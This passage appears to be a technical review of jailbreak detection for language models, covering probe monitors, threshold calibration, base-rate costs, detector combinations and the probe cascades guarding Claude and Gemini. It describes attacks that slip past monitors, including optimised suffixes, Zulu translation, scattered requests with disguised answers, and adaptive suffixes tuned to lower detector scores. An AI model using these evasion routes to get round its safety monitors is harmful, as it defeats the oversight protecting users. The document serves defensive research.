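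When Tehabsim and colleagues set the thresholds on ToxicChat instead, MTK's false-alarm rate fell to between 3.2% and 5.4%. Its average detection rate also fell, from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. Much of its apparent success had come from flagging too many prompts of every kind.

*SpecGuard* (2026) describes the same problem in detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Its detection signal still worked on a different task but needed a different threshold. Calibrating on real users doesn't solve the problem permanently, because groups of users differ. Tehabsim and colleagues found that thresholds carried over between ToxicChat and WildChat better than from Dolly to either, but still not exactly.

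Detectors therefore need to be compared at the same false-alarm rate. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) treated the model's own refusals as a detector and set each monitor to flag exactly as many benign prompts as the model refused. Monitors that read the last template token caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the model refused 32%. Part of that gain came from replies that were refusals in substance but contained none of the phrases used to identify refusals.

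### Low detection despite a high AUROC

The next table gives the average detection rate across the twelve attack families after calibration on real users. The first figure in each cell is for a 1% false-alarm limit and the second is for a 5% limit.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 12.5% / 57.0% | 17.4% / 74.2% | 16.0% / 60.8% | 36.9% / 55.4% |
| Linear probe | 36.3% / 70.5% | 41.6% / 68.3% | 28.6% / 50.6% | 18.8% / 40.3% |
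| GradSafe | 22.0% / 69.7% | 20.0% / 64.6% | 17.8% / 35.0% | 21.3% / 41.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.9% / 48.8% | 1.2% / 8.5% | 0.8% / 9.4% | 26.8% / 52.9% |
| Windowed perplexity | 17.1% / 25.2% | 16.0% / 23.3% | 12.3% / 21.3% | 8.5% / 12.1% |

With a false-alarm budget of 1%, the linear probe on Llama-3 caught the largest share of attacks, 41.6%. Its actual false-alarm rate was only 0.4%, so a slightly lower threshold would have caught more attacks within the budget. MTK had the highest average AUROC of any detector, 0.962 on Llama-3, but caught only 17.4% of attacks there.

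This is possible because AUROC equals the share of benign prompts that an attack outscores, averaged over attacks. If every attack outscored exactly 94% of benign prompts, the AUROC would be 0.94. A threshold with 5% false alarms would catch none of these attacks, and one with 7% would catch them all. For an AUROC of $A$ and a false-positive rate of $\alpha$, the only guarantee is

$$\mathrm{TPR} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-A}{\alpha}.$$

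At $\alpha = 0.01$, the AUROC must exceed 0.99 before it guarantees that the detector catches anything.

MTK on Llama-2 comes close to this extreme case for SAA, a family of attacks that combine a hand-written template with a suffix found by random search. It caught 11.4% of SAA prompts at a false alarm rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. This is a threshold failure, because the detector scores the attacks above most benign prompts, but most of them fall below the stricter threshold. In a ranking failure, the detector doesn't reliably score attacks above benign prompts. The table compares results for SAA.

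| Detector and model | AUROC on SAA | SAA caught, 5% budget | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK, Llama-2 | 0.942 | 11.4% | threshold |
| MTK, Llama-3 | 0.918 | 0.2% | threshold |
| Linear probe, Llama-3 | 0.586 | 0% | ranking |
| HiddenDetect, Llama-3 | 0.090 | 0% | ranking |
| Windowed perplexity, Llama-3 | 1.000 | 100% | none |

MTK caught 0.2% of attacks, despite an AUROC of 0.918, because the SAA scores were bunched just below the threshold. If the attack and benign scores had followed normal distributions of equal width, the same AUROC would have meant detecting about 63% of attacks.

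HiddenDetect's AUROC of 0.090 means that SAA prompts usually score below harmless ones. I would expect this from a detector of refusal words if the attack strongly suppresses refusal, but Tehabsim and colleagues did not measure the refusal direction in these prompts. Windowed perplexity catches every SAA prompt on three of the four models even with a 1% budget, so it could be paired with a probe.

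The SAA prompts in the public test data all contain the same harmful request, so the misses might have depended on that request. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore put 850 different requests into SAA templates. Removing the suffix raised the share of these prompts that MTK caught from 0.7% to 96.9% on Llama-3 and from 11.2% to 93.5% on Llama-2, so the suffix causes most of the misses on these two models.

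With thresholds set to allow 5% false alarms, 11 of the 16 pairings of an internal detector with a model caught less than 20% of the attacks in at least one family, despite an AUROC of at least 0.85 on that family. Nine pairings still did so when SAA was excluded, and in eight of them the missed family was translation into Zulu.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) reports a similar gap on a much newer model, Gemma-4-31B, using 647 harmful requests reworded to sound less explicit. A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.91 on these requests but flagged only 43% of them with a 1% budget. The probe flagged 21% of those the model would answer.

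### Adding examples of the missing family

An obvious fix for a missed attack family is to give the detector examples of it. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious references with SAA-style prompts and reset the threshold for 5% false alarms. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts. Each cell gives the detection rate for SAA, then the average rate for the other eleven families.

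| Model | Original references | Ordinary replacements | SAA-style replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% / 61.0% | 0% / 55.5% | 70.6% / 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% / 78.5% | 0.2% / 78.9% | 100% / 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% / 47.2% | 35.7% / 41.7% | 32.4% / 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% / 56.3% | 0.9% / 55.9% | 100% / 49.2% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the new references raised SAA detection to 100% but lowered detection of the other families by about six or seven points. On Llama-2, detection of the other families fell about as much in the control, so the SAA examples probably didn't cause that loss. On Mistral, the new references lowered SAA detection and reduced average detection of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%.

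This happens because a new malicious reference in MTK can become one of the nearest neighbours of any prompt, benign or not, and change what the isolation forest treats as normal. On Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna, SAA prompts originally had fewer malicious references among their nearest neighbours than benign prompts did. The experiment did not test a linear probe, which would respond to new examples by changing its weights instead.

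The random choice of references also affects detection. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew MTK's references for Mistral and kept the test prompts fixed, SAA detection ranged from 0% to 100%. The random seeds in MTK's published code gave the highest average AUROC of about 50 runs on three models and the second highest on Llama-2. A developer who tests only one set of references could easily misjudge which attacks the monitor covers.

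### Which attacks the detection rates count

The attacks above were all published ones, and none had been adapted to evade the detectors. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* tested adaptive attacks, optimising suffixes both to produce a harmful answer and to lower the detector's score. With thresholds set for 5% false alarms, HiddenDetect caught 4% of these attacks on Llama-2 and none on Vicuna, GradSafe caught 12% and none respectively, and MTK caught 76% and 85%. MTK's score has no usable gradient, so the attack on it had to optimise a substitute. A better substitute might lower MTK's detection rate much further.

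The averages also depend on how the data divide attacks into families. Three of the twelve families are persuasion attacks that differ only in which model wrote them. Each of these has fewer than 50 prompts but counts as much as a family with 500. An operator whose users mostly try one kind of attack could see a much higher or lower detection rate than the average.

Some results may also understate what a detector can do, because Tehabsim and colleagues had to adapt GradSafe for three of the models and used a version of HiddenDetect adapted for text-only models.

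The detection rates count attack prompts whether or not the model would have given a harmful answer. In a manual check of 40 answers that an automatic judge had labelled harmful, only three contained harmful help that someone could act on. The attacks missed in these tables would therefore often have produced no usable harmful help.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a detector that catches 41.6% of attacks with 1% false alarms screens a million prompts, of which 100 are attacks. It catches about 42 attacks and flags about 10,000 harmless prompts, so roughly one alarm in 240 is real. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made the same point about computer intrusions, where the false-alarm rate limits a detector's usefulness because attacks are rare.

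The calculation is simplest in odds, as *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) sets it out:

$$\frac{P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm})}{P(\text{harmless} \mid \text{alarm})} = \frac{\mathrm{TPR}}{\mathrm{FPR}} \times \frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{harmless})} = \frac{0.416}{0.01} \times \frac{100}{999{,}900} \approx \frac{1}{240}.$$

An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by about 42, but those odds start at about 1 to 10,000. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.004% with no loss of detection. Lowering the false-positive rate usually lowers detection too. In the MTK paper's tests on GCG, cutting the rate from 1% to 0.1% reduced MTK's detection from 74% to 19%. Such strict thresholds are also hard to set, because at 0.004% a developer would need about 24,000 benign prompts to expect one above the threshold.

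A service that blocks every prompt that raises an alarm turns away 10,000 harmless requests to stop 42 attacks. Most of those requests can still get an answer if the service instead sends flagged prompts to a slower, more accurate check. Cunningham and colleagues built this kind of system, called a cascade, for Claude. Suppose, for illustration, that the second check stops 90% of the attacks it receives and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless prompts. The last row uses the same probe with a 5% budget, at which it caught 68.3% of attacks.

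| Response to an alarm | Prompts checked again | Attacks stopped | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block, 1% budget | 0 | 42 | 10,000 |
| Escalate, 1% budget | 10,000 | 37 | 100 |
| Escalate, 5% budget | 50,000 | 61 | 500 |

Escalation lets the operator catch more attacks by accepting more false alarms from the probe, while blocking far fewer harmless prompts. If the second check takes as much compute as answering the prompt, it increases compute use by about 1% with the stricter threshold and 5% with the looser one. The second check would probably have a higher error rate on escalated prompts than on ordinary traffic, because a harmless question that triggers the probe may also trigger the second check.

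MTK's developers recommend human review of flagged prompts instead of silent blocking. In tests by Jain and colleagues, a windowed perplexity filter flagged about one benign prompt in eleven. They similarly considered this rate too high for blocking, but thought the filter could be useful if other defences handled the flagged prompts. Human review of 10,000 alarms would take about 167 hours at a minute each, however, so an automatic check would have to come first.

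Loosening the threshold helps most when a probe missed attacks because its threshold was too strict. On Llama-2, MTK would have caught every SAA prompt if it had escalated 7.6% of harmless prompts instead of 5.4%. But on Llama-3, HiddenDetect would have had to escalate about nine in ten harmless prompts to catch a typical SAA attack, which is little better than sending every prompt to the second check.

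## Combining detectors that miss different attacks

An operator can add a second detector and raise an alarm when either one flags a prompt, instead of loosening the first detector's threshold. Suppose each detector flags 0.5% of harmless prompts and catches 40% of attacks. Together they flag at most 1% of harmless prompts. If their misses are independent, both miss 36% of attacks (0.6 × 0.6), so the pair catches 64%. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the pair still catches only 40%.

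Most pairs fall somewhere between. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use a formula that covers all these cases. If the detectors have miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$, and their misses have correlation $\rho$, the share of attacks that both miss is

$$m_{12} = m_1 m_2 + \rho\,\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, 48% of attacks in the example get past both detectors, so the pair catches 52%. The fair comparison is with a single detector that has the whole 1% budget. If that detector would catch 50%, adding the second one gains only two percentage points.

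Unrelated detectors tend to miss the same attacks, because some attacks are hard for both. Suppose half of all attacks use persona framing and half use program code, and each detector catches 80% of the persona attacks and none of the code attacks. If their misses on persona attacks are independent, the pair catches 96% of the persona attacks and none of the code attacks, or 48% overall. To do much better, the operator needs detectors that catch different families of attacks.

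Results from *CT0* (2026) show that adding a second detector can catch more attacks without outperforming the first detector at the same false-positive rate. A fast classifier screens each request and passes uncertain cases to a slower generative one. On WildJailbreak, adding the slower classifier raised the share of harmful requests caught from 88.9% to 94.4% and the false-positive rate from 6.7% to 14.8%. With a lower threshold, the fast classifier alone caught 95.5% at a false-positive rate of 16.2%. It could catch about 94.5% at 14.8% by switching at random between its two thresholds, so the second classifier added nothing at that rate. Used alone on every request, the slower classifier caught about 97% at nearly the same false-positive rate.

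### Two signals, or two places to read them

A harmfulness probe and a refusal probe are an obvious pair to combine. In the earlier worked example, modelled on the attacks that Chua and colleagues measured, this pair catches the persona and rewriting attacks but still misses the code attack.

The way a developer combines the scores matters. If both probes read the same hidden state $h$, a weighted sum of their projections is

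$$a\,(v_{\text{harm}}\cdot h) + b\,(v_{\text{ref}}\cdot h) = (a\,v_{\text{harm}} + b\,v_{\text{ref}})\cdot h,$$

which is just another single-direction probe. Applying a threshold to each score separately avoids this. Suppose the two scores of harmless prompts are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Raising an alarm when either score exceeds 2 flags 4.5% of these prompts. A rule based on the sum needs a threshold of 2.4 to flag the same share. The rewritten request scored −1 for harmfulness and 3 for refusal, so the either-probe rule catches it, but its sum of 2 is too low. The sum works better for an attack that leaves both scores at 1.8.

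Chua and colleagues did not test the pair as a monitor, so its false-alarm rate on real traffic is unknown. A refusal probe would probably add false alarms by flagging harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses.

Combined detectors can also read the same kind of signal in two places. Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, did this with diffusion language models, which start with a row of blank response tokens and fill them in over several steps. These models therefore have hidden states for the response before writing any of it. One linear probe used the states averaged over the prompt, and the other used the states averaged over the blank response. Both were trained on plain harmful requests and harmless ones, with no jailbreaks.

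The table gives results for LLaDA-8B. ReNeLLM hides a request inside a harmless-looking task, and DIJA is an attack designed for diffusion models. The first four rows show the share of harmful prompts that produced harmful answers, and the last row shows how many safe but alarming-sounding questions went unanswered.

| | No detector | Prompt probe | Response probe | Either probe | Weighted score |
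|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 100% | 1.7% | 30.0% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| ReNeLLM | 100% | 23.3% | 39.4% | 18.9% | 14.4% |
| DIJA | 97.1% | 63.4% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 8.6% |
| Average of nine sets | 63.3% | 11.3% | 11.6% | 3.7% | 3.3% |
| XSTest questions refused | 12.2% | 12.2% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 15.6% |

The two probes do well on different attack families, so combining them gives much better results on average. The second probe helps much less within a single family. On PAIR and DIJA, flagging an attack when either probe detects it works only as well as using the better probe alone. On ReNeLLM, 9% of attacks would have succeeded if the probes' misses were independent, but 19% did.

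The weighted score averages the two probes' probabilities and applies one threshold. It is not a single-direction probe, because the two probes read different tokens and each score passes through a sigmoid before averaging. It led to fewer refusals of XSTest questions than the either-probe rule, but slightly more refusals of ordinary benchmark questions (0.74% compared with 0.56%).

These comparisons do not hold the false-alarm rate fixed, so some of the gain over the prompt probe may come from refusing more prompts of every kind. A few extra refusals are unlikely to explain the whole improvement on DIJA, though. Combining the probes also helps little when both miss most of the attacks. On another diffusion model, Dream-7B, ReNeLLM succeeded 89% of the time against the prompt probe, 100% against the response probe and 87% against the weighted score.

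In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, Mitra (2026) argues for a probe on the first few tokens of the answer. Mitra reasons that a detector which compares a hidden state with a benign reference cannot flag an attack whose state falls within that reference, and that repeating the check at each token does not help while the states still look benign. A probe trained on states from the start of harmful answers might detect that the model has begun to comply. It can run only after the model starts writing, because an ordinary language model has no response states before then. Mitra also ran experiments, but according to a note added in November 2026, errors in the evaluation code leave their results unsupported.

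The argument alone is weak support for response probes, because an attack could also make the probe classify the start of the answer as benign. The strong harmfulness signal that Chua and colleagues found in answers to PAIR prompts is better evidence.

### Richer probes and more layers

A single non-linear probe could in principle learn to raise an alarm when either of two signals is high. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, found no benefit from this flexibility. Making the probe non-linear changed AUROC by −0.001 ± 0.011. Low-rank probes, which use a few directions, matched the linear probe in 201 of 210 comparisons.

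The non-linear test measured how well probes distinguish true statements from false ones, so it doesn't show whether flexibility would help with jailbreaks. Even if it would, a non-linear probe could learn the either-signal rule only from training data in which one signal sometimes rises without the other. Plain harmful requests raise both signals, so training on them wouldn't favor that rule.

Reading more of the model's activations was more useful. Wu and Wei compared a linear probe on the last token with Cunningham and colleagues' probe, which reads every layer at every token. In a 7-billion-weight model, the last-token probe has 3,584 weights and the other has 100,352. The smaller probe needed fewer labelled examples to approach its best performance, but the larger one overtook it when there were many. A developer with only a few hundred examples of a new attack may therefore do better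 with the smaller probe.

Probes at different layers can also pick up different information, though it isn't always useful. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied prompt injections, some direct and others hidden, either inside a story or by being split across sentences. In Qwen3-4B, probes at every layer perfectly distinguished the hidden injections from the direct ones, and the two kinds were especially far apart at the first layer.

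Wen and colleagues then took runs in which the model obeyed a hidden injection. At layer 30 of 36, they replaced the last prompt token's state with the average from runs in which the model had resisted direct injections. The model then resisted 96.5% of the time, compared with 42.1% when they used the average state from harmless prompts. Hidden and direct injections therefore seem to share part of a mechanism in the late layers, despite their early differences.

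If jailbreaks behave the same way, two late-layer probes may largely duplicate each other. An early probe would add different information, but much of it would be about wording. In the same study, early-layer detectors got worse when attackers disguised words with simple character substitutions, while the best late-layer detector remained effective.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested an early-layer and a middle-layer probe together on Vicuna-7B. The early probe separated two collections of harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.87, but harmful from harmless prompts with only 0.64, so it mostly detected topic or source. Attacks succeeded 75% of the time against the pair, 73% against the middle-layer probe alone and 74% with no defence. Under attacks optimised against each safeguard, the middle-layer probe's detection rate fell from 89% to zero. The early probe also caught nothing, so combining the two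 did not help. A separate text classifier's detection rate fell only from 98% to 96%.

A developer could instead train a specialist probe for each kind of misuse. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tried this for deception. Choosing one probe for all kinds of deception raised AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline, whereas choosing the best probe for each kind raised it by 0.108. The 0.108 gain is an upper bound, because the researchers matched probes to kinds after seeing the results. On synthetic data, specialists often beat the baseline when the kind of deception was known in advance. When the kind of misuse isn't known in advance, the developer has to run every specialist and divide the allowed false alarms among them. With ten probes and a total limit of 1%, each could flag only about 0.1% of harmless prompts, unless their false alarms overlapped.

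### Adding detectors that read the text

A perplexity filter measures how unpredictable a prompt's text is, while a harmfulness probe looks for signs of harm in the model's activations. In tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, the filter caught SAA prompts that the linear probe missed. Alotaibi and Ahmed's version caught every prompt with an optimised suffix but none of 100 readable attacks. Since such a filter works well against one kind of attack that a probe can miss, an operator could allot it a small share of the acceptable false alarms and leave most of them for the probe.

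A text classifier has broader coverage than a probe. Cunningham and colleagues found that averaging a probe's score with a small text classifier's score worked better than using either alone. They also found that the probe's and classifier's scores were less correlated with each other than the scores of two text classifiers were.

Alotaibi and Ahmed found that more detectors are not always better. They tested a stack of seven safeguards: their two probes, a perplexity filter, a test for odd characters, a text classifier with 8 billion weights, a system prompt that encouraged refusal, and a method that took a vote over altered copies of the prompt. The table shows attack success on Vicuna-7B.

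| Defence | Best member alone | Predicted from separate tests | Whole stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six safeguards, no text classifier | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| All seven safeguards | 3% | 2% | 2% |

The prediction counts a harmful request as successful only if it got past every safeguard when each was tested separately. For the stack of six safeguards, the predicted improvement over the best single safeguard was 18 points, but the actual improvement was 8. Once the text classifier was included, the other six made no measurable difference. However, a second attack method succeeded against the text classifier 19% of the time, so it is not sufficient on its own.

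Combining the safeguards greatly increased false refusals. Without safeguards, the model refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones. It refused 26 with the text classifier and 83 with the full stack. The model had answered 23 of those 83 prompts with any single safeguard in place. Two of the safeguards change how the model generates its answer, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone. The combined false-alarm rate is guaranteed not to exceed the sum of the individual rates only when no detector changes the others' inputs.

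Alotaibi and Ahmed found that measuring how often two detectors fail on the same requests can be a misleading way to choose a pair. The correlation between pairs of the six weaker safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, but two separate runs of the same attack on the undefended model also had a correlation of 0.62. Most of the apparent overlap came from the requests themselves, since some succeeded against the model much more easily than others.

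Thresholds can distort the correlation too. On a shared set of 800 attack prompts, the perplexity filter and the early probe had a correlation of 1. Neither blocked any prompts, so both had the same record of failures as having no defence. A developer should compare a pair's misses within each attack family, at thresholds where both detectors catch some attacks.

### Rules over many small concepts

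The designs above raise an alarm when any detector does or when an average score is high, but a rule can also require several signals together. In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to recognize 23 narrow concepts, such as making a threat, building trust, discussing tax or telling someone to click a link. To get training data, they prompted the model to revise short texts while thinking about one concept, and recorded its attention outputs. While the model writes an answer, the detector estimates which concepts are present at each token.

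Written rules then combine the concepts. The rule for tax scams requires a threat and the topic of taxation. The rule for phishing requires content creation and at least one of three concepts: telling someone to click, telling someone to provide something, or personal information. In most tests, a rule could use any concept detected earlier in the conversation, so the concepts did not have to appear at the same token.

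Requiring two concepts lowers both the false alarm rate and the detection rate. If the detector wrongly finds each concept in 10% of harmless conversations, and these errors are independent, a rule that requires both raises a false alarm in 1% of them. If it finds each concept in 95% of real scams, again independently, the rule catches about 90% of them. But the errors may not be independent. A harmless conversation with a worried taxpayer might easily trigger both concepts in the tax-scam rule.

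Rozenfeld and colleagues tested detection of nine kinds of misuse on Mistral-7B. Each test used conversations that broke the rule and 500 harmless ones on similar subjects. GAVEL had an average AUROC of 0.99 and a false-positive rate of almost zero. A classifier trained on the activations for each whole category had an AUROC of 0.97 and flagged 7% of the harmless conversations overall and 35% of those in the phishing test. Because the AUROCs are close, a better threshold might remove some of the difference in false positives.

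GAVEL was less consistent on ordinary conversations, flagging 0.8% of one collection but 8.8% of another, UltraChat. Nine rules that each flag 1% of conversations could together flag up to 9%, so a long list of precise rules can still produce many alarms. GPT-4.1 generated both the misuse conversations and the concept examples, which may have made detection easier.

GAVEL monitors the model's internal activity as it writes, so it could catch a harmful answer regardless of the internal route that led to it. The tests offer some support for this. GPT-4, when told what to look for, did as well as GAVEL on undisguised conversations. When harmless chatter diluted the harmful content, GPT-4's detection fell to 12% for delusional conversations and 15% for election propaganda, while GAVEL's stayed above 85% in every category. But Rozenfeld and colleagues did not compare the standard jailbreak families,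 and GAVEL's rules can only catch kinds of harm that someone has described.

### Detecting a new attack from a series of prompts

When every detector misses a new attack, a change may still be detectable across a series of prompts. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests whether recent attack prompts could all have come from one known source, meaning a known attack method used on a particular model.

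For each known source $k$, they measure how far a new prompt's hidden state $x$ lies from that source's average, allowing for how much its prompts vary. They call this distance $S_k(x)$ and compare it with the distances $R_{k,i}$ of $n_k$ held-out prompts from the same source:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : R_{k,i} \ge S_k(x)\}}{n_k + 1}.$$

If 4 of 99 held-out prompts are at least as far away as the new one, the p-value is 5/100, or 0.05. A small p-value is evidence that the prompt did not come from source $k$.

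An alarm requires strong evidence against every known source. Otherwise, a series of ordinary PAIR prompts would raise an alarm because they do not look like GCG. The first detector, Persist-3, averages $-\log p_k$ over the last ten prompts for each source and takes the smallest average. It raises an alarm if this stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row. The average should be about 1 for prompts that come from source $k$, and the threshold was 2.39 in one version of the test. The second detector, SR-DKW, accumulates evidence over the whole series.

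Qian and colleagues used eleven attack methods and four models, treating each method in turn as the unseen one. Persist-3 detected the switch to a new method in 45.8% of series, and SR-DKW did so in 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in the 1,835 series from a single known source. Methods that resembled a known one were the hardest to detect. Missing these methods may matter less, because detectors trained on the known method are more likely to catch them.

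They also added each detector to two existing guardrails, MTK and a text classifier called Prompt Guard 2. After an alarm, the system escalated every later prompt in the series. The table shows the share of originally successful attacks that each system intercepted, assuming escalation prevents the harmful answer.

| Guardrail | Alone | With Persist-3 | With SR-DKW |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 39.7% | 47.1% | 49.7% |
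| Prompt Guard 2 | 30.4% | 37.4% | 40.0% |

Interceptions rose by 7.0 to 10.0 points, but the detectors escalated an extra 8% to 16% of the prompts. Each 100 extra escalations intercepted between five and eight successful attacks. The published rates imply that successful attacks made up about 8% to 10% of all prompts in these series, so escalating prompts at random might have intercepted about as many. This estimate is rough because the rates are averages over many test configurations. Even so, the gain in interceptions is only weak evidence that the alarms pick out the prompts most in need of review.

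A more serious limit is that the null hypothesis covers only known attacks. Harmless prompts also fall outside it, so a series of them could trigger the alarm too. The absence of false alarms in 1,835 series therefore does not show how often the detectors would flag ordinary users. An operator would first need another detector to pick out likely attacks, and that detector might miss the new ones. Among prompts already identified as attacks, however, an alarm could indicate that a new method is in use and that the operator should collect examples for retraining.

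## Probe monitors for Claude and Gemini

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have built monitors that pair a probe with a language model, and each published details in January 2026. Anthropic's system checks whether Claude is helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In tests on live traffic it flagged 0.05% of requests, and in over 1,700 hours of paid attacks nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all eight test questions. Google's probes check prompts to Gemini for requests to help with cyberattacks, and nearly all missed more than 1% of known jailbreaks. Neither team tested a refusal direction, so these results don't show how well a monitor based on one would work.

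### Reading the answer together with the prompt

Anthropic's previous system used two text classifiers, one for the prompt and one for the answer without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues found two classes of attack that got past them. The first scattered a harmful request among harmless material and had the model reassemble it. The second had the model disguise its answer, sometimes so well that the answer made sense only alongside the prompt.

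Such attacks also make the model less capable. Two attacks that combined scattering and disguise lowered Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. Because one attack lowered the score much less than the other, Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers could find versions that reduce capability even less.

Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then uses it as context to score the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes. Scattered fragments often become recognisable once the model starts to combine them, and a disguised answer is easier to detect when the classifier also has the instructions that set up the disguise.

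To test this and its other systems, Anthropic offered rewards for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. The maximum reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the round. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Participants found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the old system and 2 in 226,000 on the new one, the exchange classifier. The rate fell by about half, but a split at least this favourable to the new system would occur about a quarter of the time if the two were equally hard to break. Four attacks got answers to all eight questions from the old system, after an average of 27 hours' work, and one did so from the new system, after 100 hours.

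### The cost of each stage

The exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the old pair, so Cunningham and colleagues turned it into a cascade. A text classifier about a third as expensive screened every exchange and sent roughly 10% to a larger one. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the cascade costs

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.43,$$

and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. A probe can remove most of this first-stage cost. On a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per state, a linear probe that reads every layer performs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate text classifier with 4 billion weights performs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

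### How the Claude probe scores an answer

The probe joins the hidden states from all layers at token $t$ into one long vector $\psi_t$ and computes a linear score:

$$z_t = W \cdot \psi_t + b.$$

A monitor that stops an answer as soon as one score is too high gives a stray token the power to interrupt a harmless reply. During training, the probe therefore averages its scores over a sliding window of $M = 16$ tokens:

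$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}.$$

Suppose the alarm threshold is 0. If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −2, the average is about −1.4 and there is no alarm. Sixteen tokens that each score 3 do raise an alarm. In use, the probe replaces the window with an exponential moving average, which has a similar effect but stores only one number instead of the last 16 scores.

The second change concerns the labels. Each training exchange has a single label, harmful or harmless, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless text and only one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the shared opening, because the same text appears under both labels. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at each token by how harmful the probe currently rates it:

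$$L = \sum_t w_t\, \mathrm{BCE}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}.$$

BCE is the cross-entropy loss for one prediction, and $\tau$, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the high scores dominate. Here are the losses for an invented exchange with three smoothed scores of −3, −3 and 2.

| True label | Equal weights | Softmax weights |
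|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.07 | 0.17 |
| Harmless | 0.74 | 2.10 |

When the exchange is harmful, equal weights penalise the low scores at the start, even though the text there may be harmless, while softmax weights nearly remove that penalty. When the exchange is harmless, softmax weights put almost the whole penalty on the one high score, which in use would have cut off a good answer. A probe that rates everything as harmless still has a high loss on harmful exchanges. If a harmful exchange scores −3 throughout, the three weights are equal and the loss is 3.05.

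### What each part contributes

Cunningham and colleagues tested probes on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers, people paid to attack the system, had sought harmful information. They set thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The probe that used all layers let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, and probes that used fewer layers consistently did worse. Smoothing and weighting each improved the probe, and using both worked best. Smoothing windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens let more attacks through.

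They also tried training on the highest probability reached so far, which resembles how a streaming monitor works. This did worse than the weighted loss, perhaps because each update then depends on only one token.

The full probe outperformed the smaller text classifier and almost matched the larger one, which Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests, a difference that matters to scientists and that the shared WildChat threshold doesn't reflect. An attack counted as stopped if the probe flagged it anywhere in the answer, even after some harmful text had appeared.

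Adding the probe to the large classifier also worked much better than adding the small classifier. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair on the test set, which usually inflates results, but equal weights did nearly as well. They attribute the gain to the probe and the large classifier making more independent errors, but the low correlation between the two scores doesn't directly show that the two miss different attacks.

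The final system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the Haiku-based classifier reads the exchange, and the system decides on a mixture of both scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

With a final threshold of 0, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −4 combine to −0.7, so the answer continues. A probe score of 4 and a classifier score of −2 combine to 1.3, so the system stops the answer. The probe affects the decision twice. It first selects which exchanges the classifier reviews, so the classifier cannot catch an attack that the probe doesn't escalate. The probe's score then counts toward the final decision.

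### Results on live traffic and under attack

The table compares the four systems. It sets the computation of the old pair of classifiers at 100.

| System | Computation | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
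| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses over 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier, but the probe accounts for only about an eightfold reduction. The rest came from the earlier cascade, in which a newer version of the larger classifier alone cut computation threefold. In an offline test, a cascade with a probe outperformed the larger classifier with a hundredth of the computation, which implies that only about 1% of exchanges needed the classifier. On live traffic the probe escalated 5.5% of exchanges, so the reduction compared with running that classifier on every exchange was closer to 18-fold.

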